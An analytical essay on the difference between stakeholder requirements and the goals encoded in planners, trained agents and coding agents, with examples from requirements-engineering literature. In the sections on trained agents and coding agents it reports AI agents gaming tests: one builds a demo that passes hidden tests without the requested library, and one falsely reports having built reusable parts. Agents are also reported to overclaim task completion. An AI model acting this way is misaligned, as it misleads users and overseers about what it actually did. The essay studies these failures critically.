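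*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) includes both kinds in its classification of goals. In its notation, the most common goal-to-be, an achievement goal, is ◇φ, which means that φ is true at some time. A maintenance goal, □φ, means that φ is always true. An achievement goal therefore has the same form as an "eventually" requirement, which Chopra rejects because nobody can observe its violation. This form is less of a problem inside an agent, which only has to recognise success in order to stop. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues add that an agent puts effort into its goals, whereas the specifications people use to verify software only describe desired behaviour.

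An agent also needs a rule for giving up a goal. In *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, Sardina and Padgham (2007) write a goal as Goal(φₛ, P, φ_f), where φₛ is the success condition, P the program for achieving it and φ_f the failure condition. If P finishes and φₛ is still false, the agent runs P again. If φₛ happens to become true before P finishes, the agent stops. Their cleaning robot adopts the goal of a clean room when it believes the room is dirty and it is not busy, and drops the goal if other work arrives.

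Researchers distinguish three policies for dropping a goal. With the goal that all five colleagues accept, they work out as follows.

- A blindly committed agent sends reminders until it believes that all five have accepted.
- A single-minded agent also stops if it believes that the goal is impossible, for instance because one colleague has left the company.
- An open-minded agent also stops if the reason for the goal has gone, for instance because the organiser has cancelled the project that the meeting was about.

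Only the open-minded agent checks whether the goal still serves a purpose. All three agents rely on their beliefs, so if the colleagues' mail programs accept invitations automatically, each agent will record five acceptances and stop, even if nobody has read the mail.

Sardina and Padgham also want an agent to treat a sub-goal differently from the goal it serves. Their example is a thirsty agent that goes to buy a can of soda and finds it sold out, though the shop has water. An agent written in the older language AgentSpeak may give up on quenching its thirst. One written in CANPLAN, on which their language builds, may wait indefinitely for more soda. In their language, the agent drops the sub-goal of buying soda and buys the water.

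### Reward functions and what trained agents pursue

In reinforcement learning, the encoded goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it selects actions, so that the total reward tends to rise. Once trained, the agent can act without the reward function, and it may pursue something that the function never rewarded.

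Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at first. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that took the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed that one too. It did far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though it could observe every penalty and the reward function was correct.

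By their definition, this is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour there fits some other task. They count an agent as capable if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. The definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally. A programmer can read a planner's goal condition in its code, but observers infer a trained agent's aim from its behaviour, and several aims may fit what it did in training.

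In another of their experiments, agents gain a point for each apple and lose one when a monster catches them. A shield destroys a monster but earns nothing by itself. The researchers trained some agents in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then ran them for 200 steps. The agents kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters and did not make this mistake. More varied training solved the problem here, but designers have to know which kinds of variety will matter. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduler that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings with friends. She always liked restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" led to the same behaviour in training, but they lead to different behaviour once she wants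 to meet by video.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model case with the same structure. The correct answer to every training question was A, and the model learned to favour that position instead of the correct answer.

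In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a small maze, most of them on one object and then on another. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs. A single score per object for each agent predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even about objects they had never met in training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. At least in these simple mazes, the latest reward function was not enough to predict what an agent would pursue.

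### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In 2018, Ortega and Maini of DeepMind distinguished three specifications of a system's objective. The ideal specification is what the designer has in mind, the design specification is what the designer implements, and the revealed specification is the objective that best describes what the system does. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines misspecification as a gap between the ideal and design specifications. Shah and colleagues place goal misgeneralisation in the gap between the design and revealed specifications. They add that a system may have no single revealed specification, because its behaviour can fit one goal in one environment and a different goal in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still distinguishes misspecified goals from misgeneralised ones.

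But the ideal specification is the designer's, and the designer may not speak for the other stakeholders. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) notes that some researchers measure AI systems against developers' intentions and others against a social standard outside the company. A recommender system can do exactly what its designers wanted and still fail to meet the social standard. The 2018 scheme also has no separate term for assumptions about the environment, the K in K, S ⊢ R.

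A newer framework for AI coding agents covers both stakeholders and assumptions. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stakeholder intent from recorded requirements, and the real world from the developers' model of it. In this framework, intent has no authoritative written form, because any statement of it becomes part of the recorded requirements. The two vocabularies compare roughly as follows.

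| | Ortega and Maini | Krentsel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | Ideal specification (the designer's) | Stakeholder intent, I |
| What someone records or implements | Design specification | Requirements, R, and evaluator, E |
| Assumptions about the environment | No separate term | Environment model, M |
| What the system does | Revealed specification | Behaviour of the program, P, in the real world, W |

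The evaluator E is whatever decides whether a program is acceptable, such as a test suite, a code review or a formal proof. It makes a mistake of its own when it accepts a program that violates R under the conditions in M. Krentsel and colleagues think that a sound proof could rule out such mistakes for a fixed R and M, but that nobody can generally certify that R matches I or that M matches W. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) makes a similar division and leaves differences between intent and specification to human approval.

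### Instructions, written specifications and tests

Several texts may specify what a language-model agent should do. Some come from the model's developer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and Anthropic's constitution, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Others come with the task, such as the instructions, guidelines, output formats and reusable skill descriptions listed in *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

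A planner's goal condition has a fixed meaning, and the program checks it mechanically. A language-model agent has to interpret the text of its goal, and in most systems the same model also decides whether it has finished. Li and colleagues found that agents claimed completion 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points more often than they passed the official evaluation. In *The Specification Paradox*, Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue that an experienced developer may ask about a contradictory or incomplete requirement, whereas an AI system may produce plausible software that follows the flawed text. They rely mainly on argument and report no measurements of their own.

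Developers can give the agent tests to run, so that it does not have to rely on its own judgment. In the loop that Krentsel and colleagues describe, an agent revises its program P until

E(P, R, M) = pass

Passing the tests then becomes an encoded goal beside the written instruction, and the agent may satisfy one without the other.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, observed this in 18 runs of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. They gave the agent a working data table written in the web framework React and asked it to reproduce the table's behaviour as a reusable library in another framework, Angular. The instructions ruled out a "monolithic" demo. A suite of 222 hidden tests checked the table's behaviour in a demonstration program, because a library does nothing visible until a program uses it. In 12 of the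 runs, the agent could run the tests and see which failed, but could not see how they worked.

In the six runs without access to the tests, the agent built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In 11 of the 12 runs with access, it used the tests and passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, the demonstration program contained its own code for at least one of the four main functions, such as sorting, and the library's version was missing or unused. To confirm this in one run, the researchers disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. In another run, the agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. In the twelfth run with access, the agent never ran the tests and built a real library that passed 161.

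Ma and colleagues do not class this as reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed measure, because a correct library would also have passed every test. The experiment used two models, with three runs of each per condition, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is, but it does show that a good test suite can leave out the main thing a user asked for. The tests checked what the table did but not whether the code was where the instruction said it should be.

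A weaker test leaves out more of what stakeholders require. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a paper on agents that rebuild existing applications, one test checked only that three fixed strings appeared on a page. The original page let users create and edit records, but the agent built a static page with the three strings and no working features.

### User input and requirements

Chopra considers it a category error to call the instruction a user types her requirement. He criticises a system proposed by Qureshi and colleagues that looks up online services to suit a user's needs and supposedly carries out requirements analysis at runtime. In his view, the user's constraints on the services are input to the system. The requirement was presumably that the system shall find services that match the user's constraints, or report failure if it cannot find any within a specified time.

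Suppose the organiser asks the scheduler for an hour before noon when all six people are free, and the scheduler has one minute to answer. If no such hour exists and the scheduler reports this after 20 seconds, the system has met its requirement even though her constraints remain unsatisfied. If it books two in the afternoon instead, it has violated the requirement. If she asks for Tuesday when she meant Thursday and the scheduler finds an hour on Tuesday, the system has still met its requirement. Next week she can enter different constraints without changing what the engineer had to build.

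Chopra's distinction can hold even though the organiser is a stakeholder who wants "before noon", provided the requirement is a general statement about all possible inputs. Together with her input, that statement implies that the scheduler must find an hour before noon or report failure within one minute from now. She can hold the system to that condition, even though "before noon" alone was never a requirement on the scheduler.

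With coding agents, the same sentence can be input to one system and a stated requirement on another. "Build a reusable library" is input to the Copilot agent and a stated requirement on the software it produces. A requirement on the agent itself might be to carry out the user's instructions or report which ones it could not carry out. An agent that built an incomplete library and listed the missing functions would meet this requirement. The run that produced the single file did not, because the agent reported that it had built the reusable parts.

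## The argument that encoded goals are not requirements

Chopra objects to calling the goals inside a running system requirements, just as he objects to calling a user's input a requirement. He describes such goals as "a declarative program to a planning-based execution engine". A declarative program specifies a result and leaves the steps to other software. With a database query, for instance, the user describes the records she wants and the database software works out how to find them. The scheduler's goal condition, free(h) ∧ chosen(h) ∧ sent(h), works the same way. A programmer who adds "h is not on a Sunday" changes what the scheduler does without modifying the planner.

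Chopra makes this argument in a few sentences criticising the 1998 paper by Feather and colleagues. He thinks they mistook the system's goals for the stakeholders' requirements, when the actual requirements were whatever led the designers to give the system those goals. He takes this to follow from Zave and Jackson's work, because a requirement may be far removed from the specification that programmers work to, and connected to it only by domain assumptions. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

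1. A stakeholder's requirement is a condition on the environment.
2. An encoded goal is a representation that a machine acts on.
3. Reaching the encoded goal secures the requirement only if certain domain assumptions hold.
4. Those assumptions can fail, and different encodings can serve the same requirement.
5. Therefore, the encoded goal is not the requirement.

Premises 1 and 2 already show that goals and requirements are different sorts of thing, since a goal is a data structure and the requirement here is a condition on six people and a room. But someone who calls a goal a requirement probably means that the goal expresses the requirement, so a system that reaches the goal has met the requirement. The argument needs premises 3 and 4 to refute that claim.

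### Requirements on the machine itself

One objection to premise 1 is that stakeholders sometimes care about the machine. Jackson lists demands that people could reasonably call requirements, for example, that a computer weigh no more than 0.25 kg or that the programmers use the language Ada. He sets them aside because his paper is about requirements in a narrower sense. Premise 1 is therefore partly a decision about which requirements to discuss.

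This weakens the argument only slightly. Jackson points out that "machine" and "environment" are relative terms. For the developers of an operating system's kernel, the environment is the rest of the same computer and the programs running on it. Similarly, a coding agent's environment includes the code it writes, so "use Ada" is a condition on that environment. A stakeholder can also check a computer's weight on a scale, whatever the computer's goal is. The argument only needs the truth of a requirement to be independent of the machine's own test for success, and this holds for requirements about weight and programming language as much as for one about a meeting.

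### Goals in people and goals in programs

One could reply to premise 2 that a planner's goals also describe the world. The fact free(Tue) is about an hour in people's lives, or at least in their calendars, so an encoded goal seems to be a condition on the environment too. An encoded goal is both a representation and a description of something, and people use the word "goal" for each.

Yu's *Agent-Oriented Modelling* distinguishes two ways of attributing goals to agents. Programmers may give a software agent data structures that represent goals and help generate its behaviour. Requirements engineers attribute goals to people and organisations to describe and analyse them, without having to assume anything about their internal mechanisms. In Yu's example, a healthcare provider treats a patient at home with the help of remote monitoring. The patient depends on the provider to treat her sickness,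 and the provider depends on her to follow a treatment plan. She also wants the plan to be flexible, and she is the one who judges whether it is flexible enough.

Suppose the monitoring software has the encoded goal of taking a blood pressure reading every six hours. If a programmer deletes that goal, the software stops taking readings, whereas the patient still wants to get well after an analyst deletes her goal from a diagram. If her doctor decides that she no longer needs the readings, the software will keep taking them until somebody changes it.

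This suggests a shorter argument for Chopra's conclusion that does not involve domain assumptions. An encoded goal and a requirement can each change while the other stays the same, so they are distinct even when they match.

Premise 2 applies less clearly to trained agents, because they may contain no explicit goal that a programmer could delete. Observers attribute goals to them, much as Yu's analysts attribute goals to people, but these goals still belong to the agent, not the stakeholder.

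### How well a goal secures a requirement

A scheduler that arranges meetings for ten people shows how much can depend on the domain assumptions in premise 3. All the figures in this example are invented. The scheduler books an hour only if it is free in all ten calendars, so every meeting it books satisfies its encoded goal. When a calendar shows a free hour, its owner really is free with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all ten people are free is then

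0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

About four meetings in ten therefore clash with something at least one person forgot to enter, though the scheduler's log would show a 100% success rate.

The exact figure assumes that the calendars' mistakes are independent. If everyone made the same mistakes at the same time, for instance because nobody had entered a public holiday, all ten people would be free 95% of the time. If no two calendars were wrong about the same hour, the ten risks of 5% would add up to 50%, so all ten would be free only half the time. Any other pattern gives a figure between 50% and 95%. With independent mistakes, each calendar would have to be right about 99.9% of the time for all ten people to be free at 99% of the meetings.

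*The calendar as a sensor* (Lovett, O'Neill and colleagues, 2010), a field study of shared office calendars, found that they do not represent reality well. Reminders and placeholders for events that never took place hid the genuine events. Such entries make people look busy when they are free, which is the opposite of the error caused by a forgotten appointment. A scheduler that relied on these calendars would pass over suitable hours, or might report that there were none. The study supports the general point that calendars are unreliable, but not the figure of 0.95.

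The engineer cannot simply encode "all ten people are free" as the goal, because the scheduler has no direct access to that fact. The engineer has to specify a test for it, such as asking everyone to confirm. If each confirmation is right with probability 0.99, all ten people will be free about 90% of the time. Getting everyone's confirmation is a better goal, but it adds the assumption that people check their commitments before they confirm.

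Physical systems depend on such assumptions too. In Jackson's lift, the sensor at each floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. A rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops, so if the controller stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car will halt 0.25 inches below the floor. If the controller's encoded goal is "sensor on and motor off", and a heavily loaded car travels only 4 inches after the motor stops, the car will halt 4.25 inches below the floor. The encoded goal is satisfied, but the passengers may trip on their way out.

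A requirement may still be met when an assumption is false. For example, if a colleague's forgotten appointment is cancelled, she can attend after all. This is consistent with Premise 3, which is only that achieving the goal does not guarantee that the requirement is met when an assumption is false.

### One requirement, several encodings

Van Lamsweerde discusses a car whose handbrake releases automatically when the driver wants to set off. The driver could press a button or speak a command, or the controller could infer her intention from other signs, such as the engine speeding up. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so the brake could come off while she is waiting on a hill. A button avoids this problem but gives her something extra to do. The designs use different conditions to serve the same requirement.

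*Optimal by Design* (Elrakaiby, Spoletini and Nuseibeh, 2020) compares two encodings in a simulated restaurant with a robot waiter. Each table goes through nine states, from empty to paid. The robot takes orders to the kitchen and brings the food, but the customers decide when to order and pay, and the kitchen announces when the food is ready. The requirement was that each table pay as many times as possible. The planner could pursue only goals that the robot can reach through its own actions, so the requirement had to be split into several goals. In this example, four planning goals corresponded to one requirement in the researchers' own language.

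Their language translates requirements into a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities and may earn a reward. The robot earns a reward when it satisfies a requirement, and a program calculates in advance the best action for every state. In simulations of 100,000 steps, the resulting controller satisfied more goals per step than the planner's controller. For example, it could wait for a second table to order and take both orders to the kitchen together, whereas the planner's controller followed each plan to the end unless a step failed.

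The two encodings led to different behaviour, so they are not identical to each other, and the requirement cannot be identical to both. This does not rule out that the requirement is identical to one of them. One could still say that the reward encoding is the requirement and that the four planning goals are a clumsy substitute for it.

That defence leads back to premise 3. The reward affects the robot's behaviour only through a model that contains many assumptions about the restaurant. In the published example, a trip to the kitchen succeeds with probability 0.8, and customers who have looked at the menu ask to order with probability 0.9. If these figures are wrong, the robot's strategy may be the best for the model but poor for the restaurant.

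Chopra would also object to the requirement itself, since nobody can observe a violation of "as many times as possible". But the difference between requirement and goal does not depend on this wording. If the owner required at least 40 payments each evening, the requirement would be falsifiable, but the robot's planner still could not take it as a single goal, because the robot cannot make customers pay.

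### Requirements defined as goals

Two prominent approaches in requirements engineering define requirements in terms of goals, which seems to contradict Chopra. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) defines a requirement as a goal that a single software agent is responsible for.

They illustrate their method with the safety injection system of a nuclear power plant, which should operate when the plant loses coolant. The software monitors water pressure, so the engineers assume that the pressure is low exactly when the plant has lost coolant. They also want to prevent injection during normal start-up and cool-down. The software cannot detect those phases, so an operator presses a "block" button when one begins and a "reset" button when it ends. The software's requirement is then

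injection signal on ⇔ pressure low ∧ ¬overridden

The software can observe or control everything in this formula. But suppose the operator forgets to press "reset" after start-up and the plant later loses coolant. The pressure is low, but the system is still overridden, so the signal stays off. The plant gets no safety injection even though the software has met its requirement.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier list a forgotten reset among the obstacles that engineers should anticipate. They also write that engineers generally need both the software requirements and the assumptions about the environment to prove that the system achieves its higher-level goals. This is Chopra's premise 3, except that they use the word "requirement" for something else. Van Lamsweerde explains elsewhere that his group first used different terms from Jackson's for the same distinction.

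| | Jackson | Van Lamsweerde's group, originally | Van Lamsweerde and Letier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition people want in the world | Requirement | System goal | Goal |
| What the software alone must ensure | Specification | Software constraint | Requirement |

This group also treats goals and requirements as separate categories in its practical work. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde gives the sizes of models from seven industrial projects. One model contained 370 goals and 160 requirements.

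Mylopoulos (2013), in *Requirements Models at Design- and Runtime*, represents requirements as goals, but he means people's goals. He summarises van Lamsweerde's idea as "requirements as goals stakeholders want" and endorses Jackson's view that requirements and specifications are distinct but logically connected. He then argues that a goal model needs more information at runtime than at design time. For a cash machine, a runtime model records whether each instance of a goal, such as a withdrawal, is waiting, running, successful or failed. If the machine suspends a withdrawal, the model records the goal as waiting, but the customer still wants her money.

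Chopra considers it uncontroversial that goal models express stakeholder requirements. He objects when designers use the goals from such a model to drive a running system and still call them requirements.

Van Lamsweerde's definitions also complicate the argument, because he counts every specification as a requirement, though not every requirement as a specification. An encoded goal that restates part of the specification therefore expresses a requirement in his sense, but one that engineers derived for the machine. The driver wants the handbrake to release at the right moment and doesn't care about the value of a variable in the controller.

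### Goals and requirements with the same content

In simple systems, the encoded goal and the requirement can look identical. Chopra mentions a requirement that the temperature of a room stay above 18°C and below 24°C. A thermostat for this room could have the encoded goal

18 < temp < 24

Whether this means the same as the requirement depends on what "temp" refers to. Van Lamsweerde describes a model by David Parnas and colleagues that distinguishes quantities in the environment from the inputs and outputs that represent them in the software. Here the quantity is the room's temperature, and the input is the sensor reading. Suppose the sensor is above a radiator and reads 22°C while the rest of the room is at 15°C.

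If "temp" refers to the sensor reading, the thermostat has reached its goal but the room still violates the requirement, so the goal and the requirement differ in content. If "temp" refers to the temperature of the room, the two have the same content, but the thermostat has not reached its goal, even though its test has passed and it has turned the heating off.

The objection is therefore correct on the second interpretation, and premise 3 needs a small change. It should refer to passing the machine's test for the goal rather than reaching the goal, since passing the test secures the requirement only under domain assumptions. This version is enough for practical purposes because the machine's behaviour depends on the test. For example, someone who notices that the heating has gone off can conclude that the room is warm enough only if they assume that the sensor is accurate.

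Even with a perfect sensor, the goal and the requirement can change separately. If the occupants have a baby and need at least 20°C, the thermostat will still allow a temperature of 18.5°C until somebody adjusts it.

### Whether the dispute is about words

Chopra expects some readers to say that he is only complaining about terminology. He replies that confusion about terms often comes from a deeper misunderstanding of the things themselves. That may be true in general, but it does not show that this particular confusion comes from such a misunderstanding.

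The conflict between Chopra's definitions and those of van Lamsweerde and Letier is mostly verbal. In the case of the nuclear plant, Chopra could drop the disputed words and agree with van Lamsweerde and Letier that the software did its part, the operator did not, and the plant lacked emergency cooling. They would differ only about which statement to call a requirement.

Other disagreements remain when the words change. Someone who infers from the scheduler's log that all ten people could attend every meeting is wrong about 40% of the meetings, whatever she calls the scheduler's goal. Calling it a requirement can encourage this mistake, because a manager who reads "requirement met: 100%" has little reason to look for clashes. Feather and colleagues may have made a mistake of this kind, or they may only have used "requirement" more broadly than Chopra does. Van Lamsweerde was one of the co-authors,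 so a difference in vocabulary is probably at least part of the explanation.

### When a goal can stand in for a requirement

Sometimes an engineer can safely check the encoded goal instead of the requirement. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Its stakeholders want only one thing, that for every pair of inputs x and y the output be

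(x + y) mod 256

which is the remainder when the sum is divided by 256. The circuit operates under fixed rules of Boolean logic. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a computer can check them all. If the circuit gives the right output for every pair, it meets the requirement.

This works because Krentsel and colleagues limit both what the stakeholders want and the conditions under which the circuit operates. They note that the result covers only this one property. It does not cover speed, power consumption, heat tolerance or behaviour after a fault, so a chip with a correct design may still respond too slowly or fail in a hot room. The limit on what stakeholders want matters just as much, because the correct output for the inputs 200 and 100 is 44, which is no use to a shopkeeper who wants the actual total, 300.

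Other fields come close to these conditions. When a program checks a formal proof, the rules of the formal system determine whether the proof is valid. But Krentsel and colleagues point out that somebody may have translated the original conjecture incorrectly, in which case the program accepts a valid proof of a different statement. When an agent has to speed up existing software, the old version shows how the new one should behave. But tests compare the two versions only on the cases they run, so if no test stores a 4 MB value, nobody has checked what happens with one. The old version may also contain errors that its users want fixed.

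The adder shows that Chopra's conclusion is too strong if it means that an encoded goal can never have the same content as a requirement. The adder's test and the stakeholders' requirement express the same condition, so the test is a reliable substitute for the requirement, but only while the two agree. If the customer later wants a ninth output bit, so that 200 + 100 comes out as 300, the old test will no longer match the requirement. Engineers can establish that a goal and a requirement agree in a particular case, but they cannot infer this just because somebody encoded the goal.

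An encoded goal can also be a better or worse substitute for a requirement, which would make no sense if the two were identical. If an hour marked free in one person's calendar is really free 95% of the time (an invented figure), an hour marked free in two calendars is really free for both people about 90% of the time. For ten people, the figure falls to about 60%. A 90% success rate may be good enough for arranging coffee between two colleagues, but probably not for a disciplinary hearing that cannot go ahead unless both of them attend.

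## When a change of sub-goal is mistaken for a change of requirement

A scheduler that e-mails people to ask for their timetables depends on a working mail server. If the server fails, a scheduler with several encoded sub-goals may telephone people instead. Anyone who mistakes its sub-goals for requirements will conclude that the system has changed its own requirements. Chopra finds this mistake in the 1998 paper by Feather and his co-authors.

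### Acceptable changes at runtime

*Reconciling System Requirements and Runtime Behavior* (Feather, Fickas and colleagues, 1998) deals with systems whose behaviour departs from their specified requirements. *An Architecture for Requirements-driven Self-reconfiguration* (Dalpiaz, Giorgini and Mylopoulos, 2009) describes the remedy as an architecture and a development process based on KAOS goal models. By later accounts, engineers anticipate deviations when they write the specification, and the system deals with unpredicted circumstances at runtime. According to Chopra, it does so by making "acceptable changes to the requirements". A goal in the model may have several alternative refinements, and if the current one fails, the system adopts another so that it can still achieve its top-level goals.

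Chopra replies that only the refinement changes. When the scheduler replaces "participants e-mailed" with "participants called", it follows a different part of its program, but the organiser still wants the same thing from it. He adds that, in hindsight, his own earlier work had "the sense of Feather et al.", citing a 2010 paper on goals and agents that he wrote with Dalpiaz, Giorgini and Mylopoulos.

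Some of the 1998 wording probably comes from KAOS, where a requirement is a goal assigned to a single software agent. A goal assigned to a single agent in the environment is an assumption, as Cailliau and van Lamsweerde add in *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*. If the scheduler stops e-mailing people and a secretary telephones them instead, the KAOS model loses a requirement and gains an assumption.

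Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's own method, from 2017, shows what stays fixed during such changes. Engineers first identify obstacles, which are conditions that stop the system from achieving a goal, and work out countermeasures. The running system then monitors how often each obstacle occurs and calculates how often a top-level goal succeeds. Suppose that either of two independent obstacles is enough to defeat a goal, and that they occur in 2% and 5% of cases. The goal then succeeds in

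0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 93.1%

of cases. If people require 95%, the system has to look for better countermeasures among those the engineers prepared.

In their example of a flood detection system, the top-level goal must succeed at least 80% of the time. It succeeds about 52% of the time without countermeasures, and 81% with the best set of countermeasures at the lowest cost that is enough to reach 80%. One countermeasure replaces the software component that measures speed with one that uses a camera. Such a switch changes the requirements in the KAOS sense, but the required 80% stays the same. If no combination of countermeasures reaches 80%, the system may ask people to adapt it by hand.

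"Acceptable changes to the requirements" can therefore be correct in KAOS terms, but neither the KAOS vocabulary nor Chopra's shows which changes the stakeholders would accept.

### Three cases on one goal tree

Dalpiaz, Borgida and colleagues, in *Runtime Goal Models*, use a meeting scheduler that can collect timetables in four ways. The stakeholders reject one of them, text messages, because of recent privacy concerns in the organisation. The relevant part of the tree is:

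```
Meetings scheduled                    AND
├── Timetables collected              OR
│   ├── participants e-mailed
│   ├── participants called
│   ├── online calendars retrieved
│   └── participants texted    (ruled out)
├── Schedule chosen
└── Location chosen
```

Suppose the stakeholders have two requirements for the scheduler, R = {t, p}, where t is "the organiser has everyone's timetable by noon on Thursday" and p is "employees receive no text messages from the scheduler". (The deadline is invented to make t falsifiable.) On Wednesday the mail server fails, and the scheduler collects the timetables another way.

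| What happens | t | p | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheduler telephones everyone | Met | Met | The sub-goal |
| The scheduler texts everyone | Met | Violated | The sub-goal |
| The stakeholders decide to accept texts, and then the scheduler texts everyone | Met | No longer a requirement | The requirement, then the sub-goal |

The scheduler achieves "timetables collected" in all three cases, so a test of this goal alone passes each time. The scheduler's log is also the same whether or not the stakeholders accepted texts beforehand. To tell those cases apart, an investigator has to find out what the stakeholders decided and when.

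If they don't accept texts until Friday, the scheduler still violated p on Wednesday, although they may forgive it. They might instead explain that they had only ever objected to texts containing personal details. In that case the actual requirement was always narrower than p, and the scheduler violated only the stated requirement.

Telephoning is harmless only if the stakeholders' objection to texts does not also apply to calls. If they were worried about software storing employees' private numbers, they might object to calls too. They left calls in the tree, which suggests that calls were acceptable, but the tree does not show why they removed the branch for texts.

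### Design-time and runtime goal models

Dalpiaz and colleagues argue that other researchers have used goal models at runtime for a purpose they were not designed for. Analysts use a design-time goal model to compare ways of achieving a goal, but to check what a running system has done, they need a runtime goal model, which must contain more information.

For example, the tree above does not specify an order, so it allows the scheduler to process Bob's reply before sending him the message. It also does not specify how many messages the scheduler may send, though the scheduler will need one for each participant. And it cannot record that one message is waiting while another has failed. Dalpiaz and colleagues keep this last kind of information in a separate tree of goal instances, which grows as events occur.

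Analysts turn a design-time model into a runtime model in three steps, none of which adds an alternative. They remove the alternatives they have rejected, specify the permitted sequences of sub-goals, and turn some of the influences between goals into constraints on timing. For instance, once the scheduling algorithm has run, the scheduler must not cancel another meeting while arranging this one.

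In the published example, the rule for collecting timetables is

(try(e-mail) ? skip : call) | calendars

The vertical bar separates two options. In one, the scheduler e-mails the participants. If this succeeds, it does nothing more ("skip"), and if it fails, it calls them. In the other, it retrieves their online calendars.

Dalpiaz and colleagues trace how a failure affects the goals in the model. The scheduler starts sending one message and then a second, which fails, so the goal "participants e-mailed" fails. The goal "timetables collected" is still running because the rule permits a call after a failed e-mail. When the call succeeds, so does "timetables collected". The goal "meetings scheduled" remains open because nobody has chosen a time or a place.

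The analysts need to remove "participants texted" from the tree before they give the tree to the running system. If it were still there, a successful text would count as success for "timetables collected", and the monitor would report no problem while the scheduler violated p.

However, removing the branch does not add p to the model. If a programmer later adds text messaging as an option, nothing in the pruned tree conflicts with it, so the engineers also need to keep p as a separate requirement and check the scheduler's outgoing messages against it.

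A runtime model can also report a failure when the scheduler has met the requirements. Suppose the scheduler telephones everyone without trying e-mail first and gets all the timetables by Wednesday evening. This meets both t and p, but the rule allows calls only after e-mail has failed, so the monitor would mark "timetables collected" as failed. The monitor has correctly detected a departure from the planned sequence, but whether that matters to anyone depends on why the analysts put e-mail first.

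### Switching machines while the requirements stay fixed

Chopra describes adaptation with Zave and Jackson's relation K, S ⊢ R. For a fixed R, engineers look for several pairs of domain assumptions and specifications that each secure it:

Sol = {(Kᵢ, Sᵢ) : Kᵢ, Sᵢ ⊢ R}

To do this, they vary the assumptions and decide which variations are worth building for, given how likely each is and how much it would cost to handle. A controller then monitors the environment, determines which Kᵢ describes it, and runs the corresponding machine Sᵢ. Chopra counts each switch from one pair to another as an adaptation and calls the arrangement a machine-switching system.

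For R = {t, p}, the scheduler might have two pairs:

- K₁: The mail server works, and people reply to e-mail before the deadline. S₁: E-mail everyone.
- K₂: The mail server is down, the telephones work, and people give their timetables when called. S₂: Call everyone.

When the server fails, the controller switches from (K₁, S₁) to (K₂, S₂). The requirements stay the same, and the controller need not represent them.

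Texting everyone is not in Sol. Suppose K₃ is the assumption that people have working mobile phones and answer texts promptly, and S₃ is a specification for texting them. Together K₃ and S₃ secure t but not p. No assumption about the telephone network can fix this, because the scheduler violates p by sending the texts.

If the stakeholders drop p, the requirements become R′ = {t}. Every pair that secures both t and p also secures t alone, so the old solutions remain available and (K₃, S₃) becomes a solution too. This change of requirements enlarges the set of solutions, whereas a switch from e-mail to telephone only selects another member of the existing set.

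The smart-home system of Dalpiaz and colleagues contains a similar switch between sub-goals. A patient has the goal of having lunch. If she can look after herself, she prepares it; otherwise, someone else does. Her ability determines which sub-goal applies, but the requirement that she has lunch stays the same.

### Requirements that depend on the situation

Sometimes the conditions that stakeholders hold a system to depend on the situation. Suppose they agree from the start that the scheduler may text people in an emergency, when it has to collect timetables within an hour. Write u for this shorter deadline. The full requirement is then

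ordinary :: {t, p}, emergency :: {u}

Chopra calls such situations modes and the whole statement a modal requirement. If the fire alarm sounds and the scheduler sends texts, different conditions apply, but the modal requirement stays the same. This differs from the case in which the stakeholders drop p, because here they agreed on the exception in advance.

A mode-switching system has a machine-switching system for each mode. One controller recognises the mode, and another selects a machine within it. Chopra's theorem is that one can flatten these two levels into one. For every mode Eᵢ and every pair (K, S) that belongs to it, the flattened system has the pair

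(K ∪ Eᵢ, S)

For the scheduler this gives three lines.

| Conditions | Machine |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, mail server works | E-mail everyone |
| Ordinary, mail server down, telephones work | Call everyone |
| Emergency, mobile network works | Text everyone |

(The table leaves out the assumptions that people reply.) Chopra defines two systems as equivalent if they run the same machine under every environmental condition. In his one-sentence proof, he says the result follows from how mode switching works.

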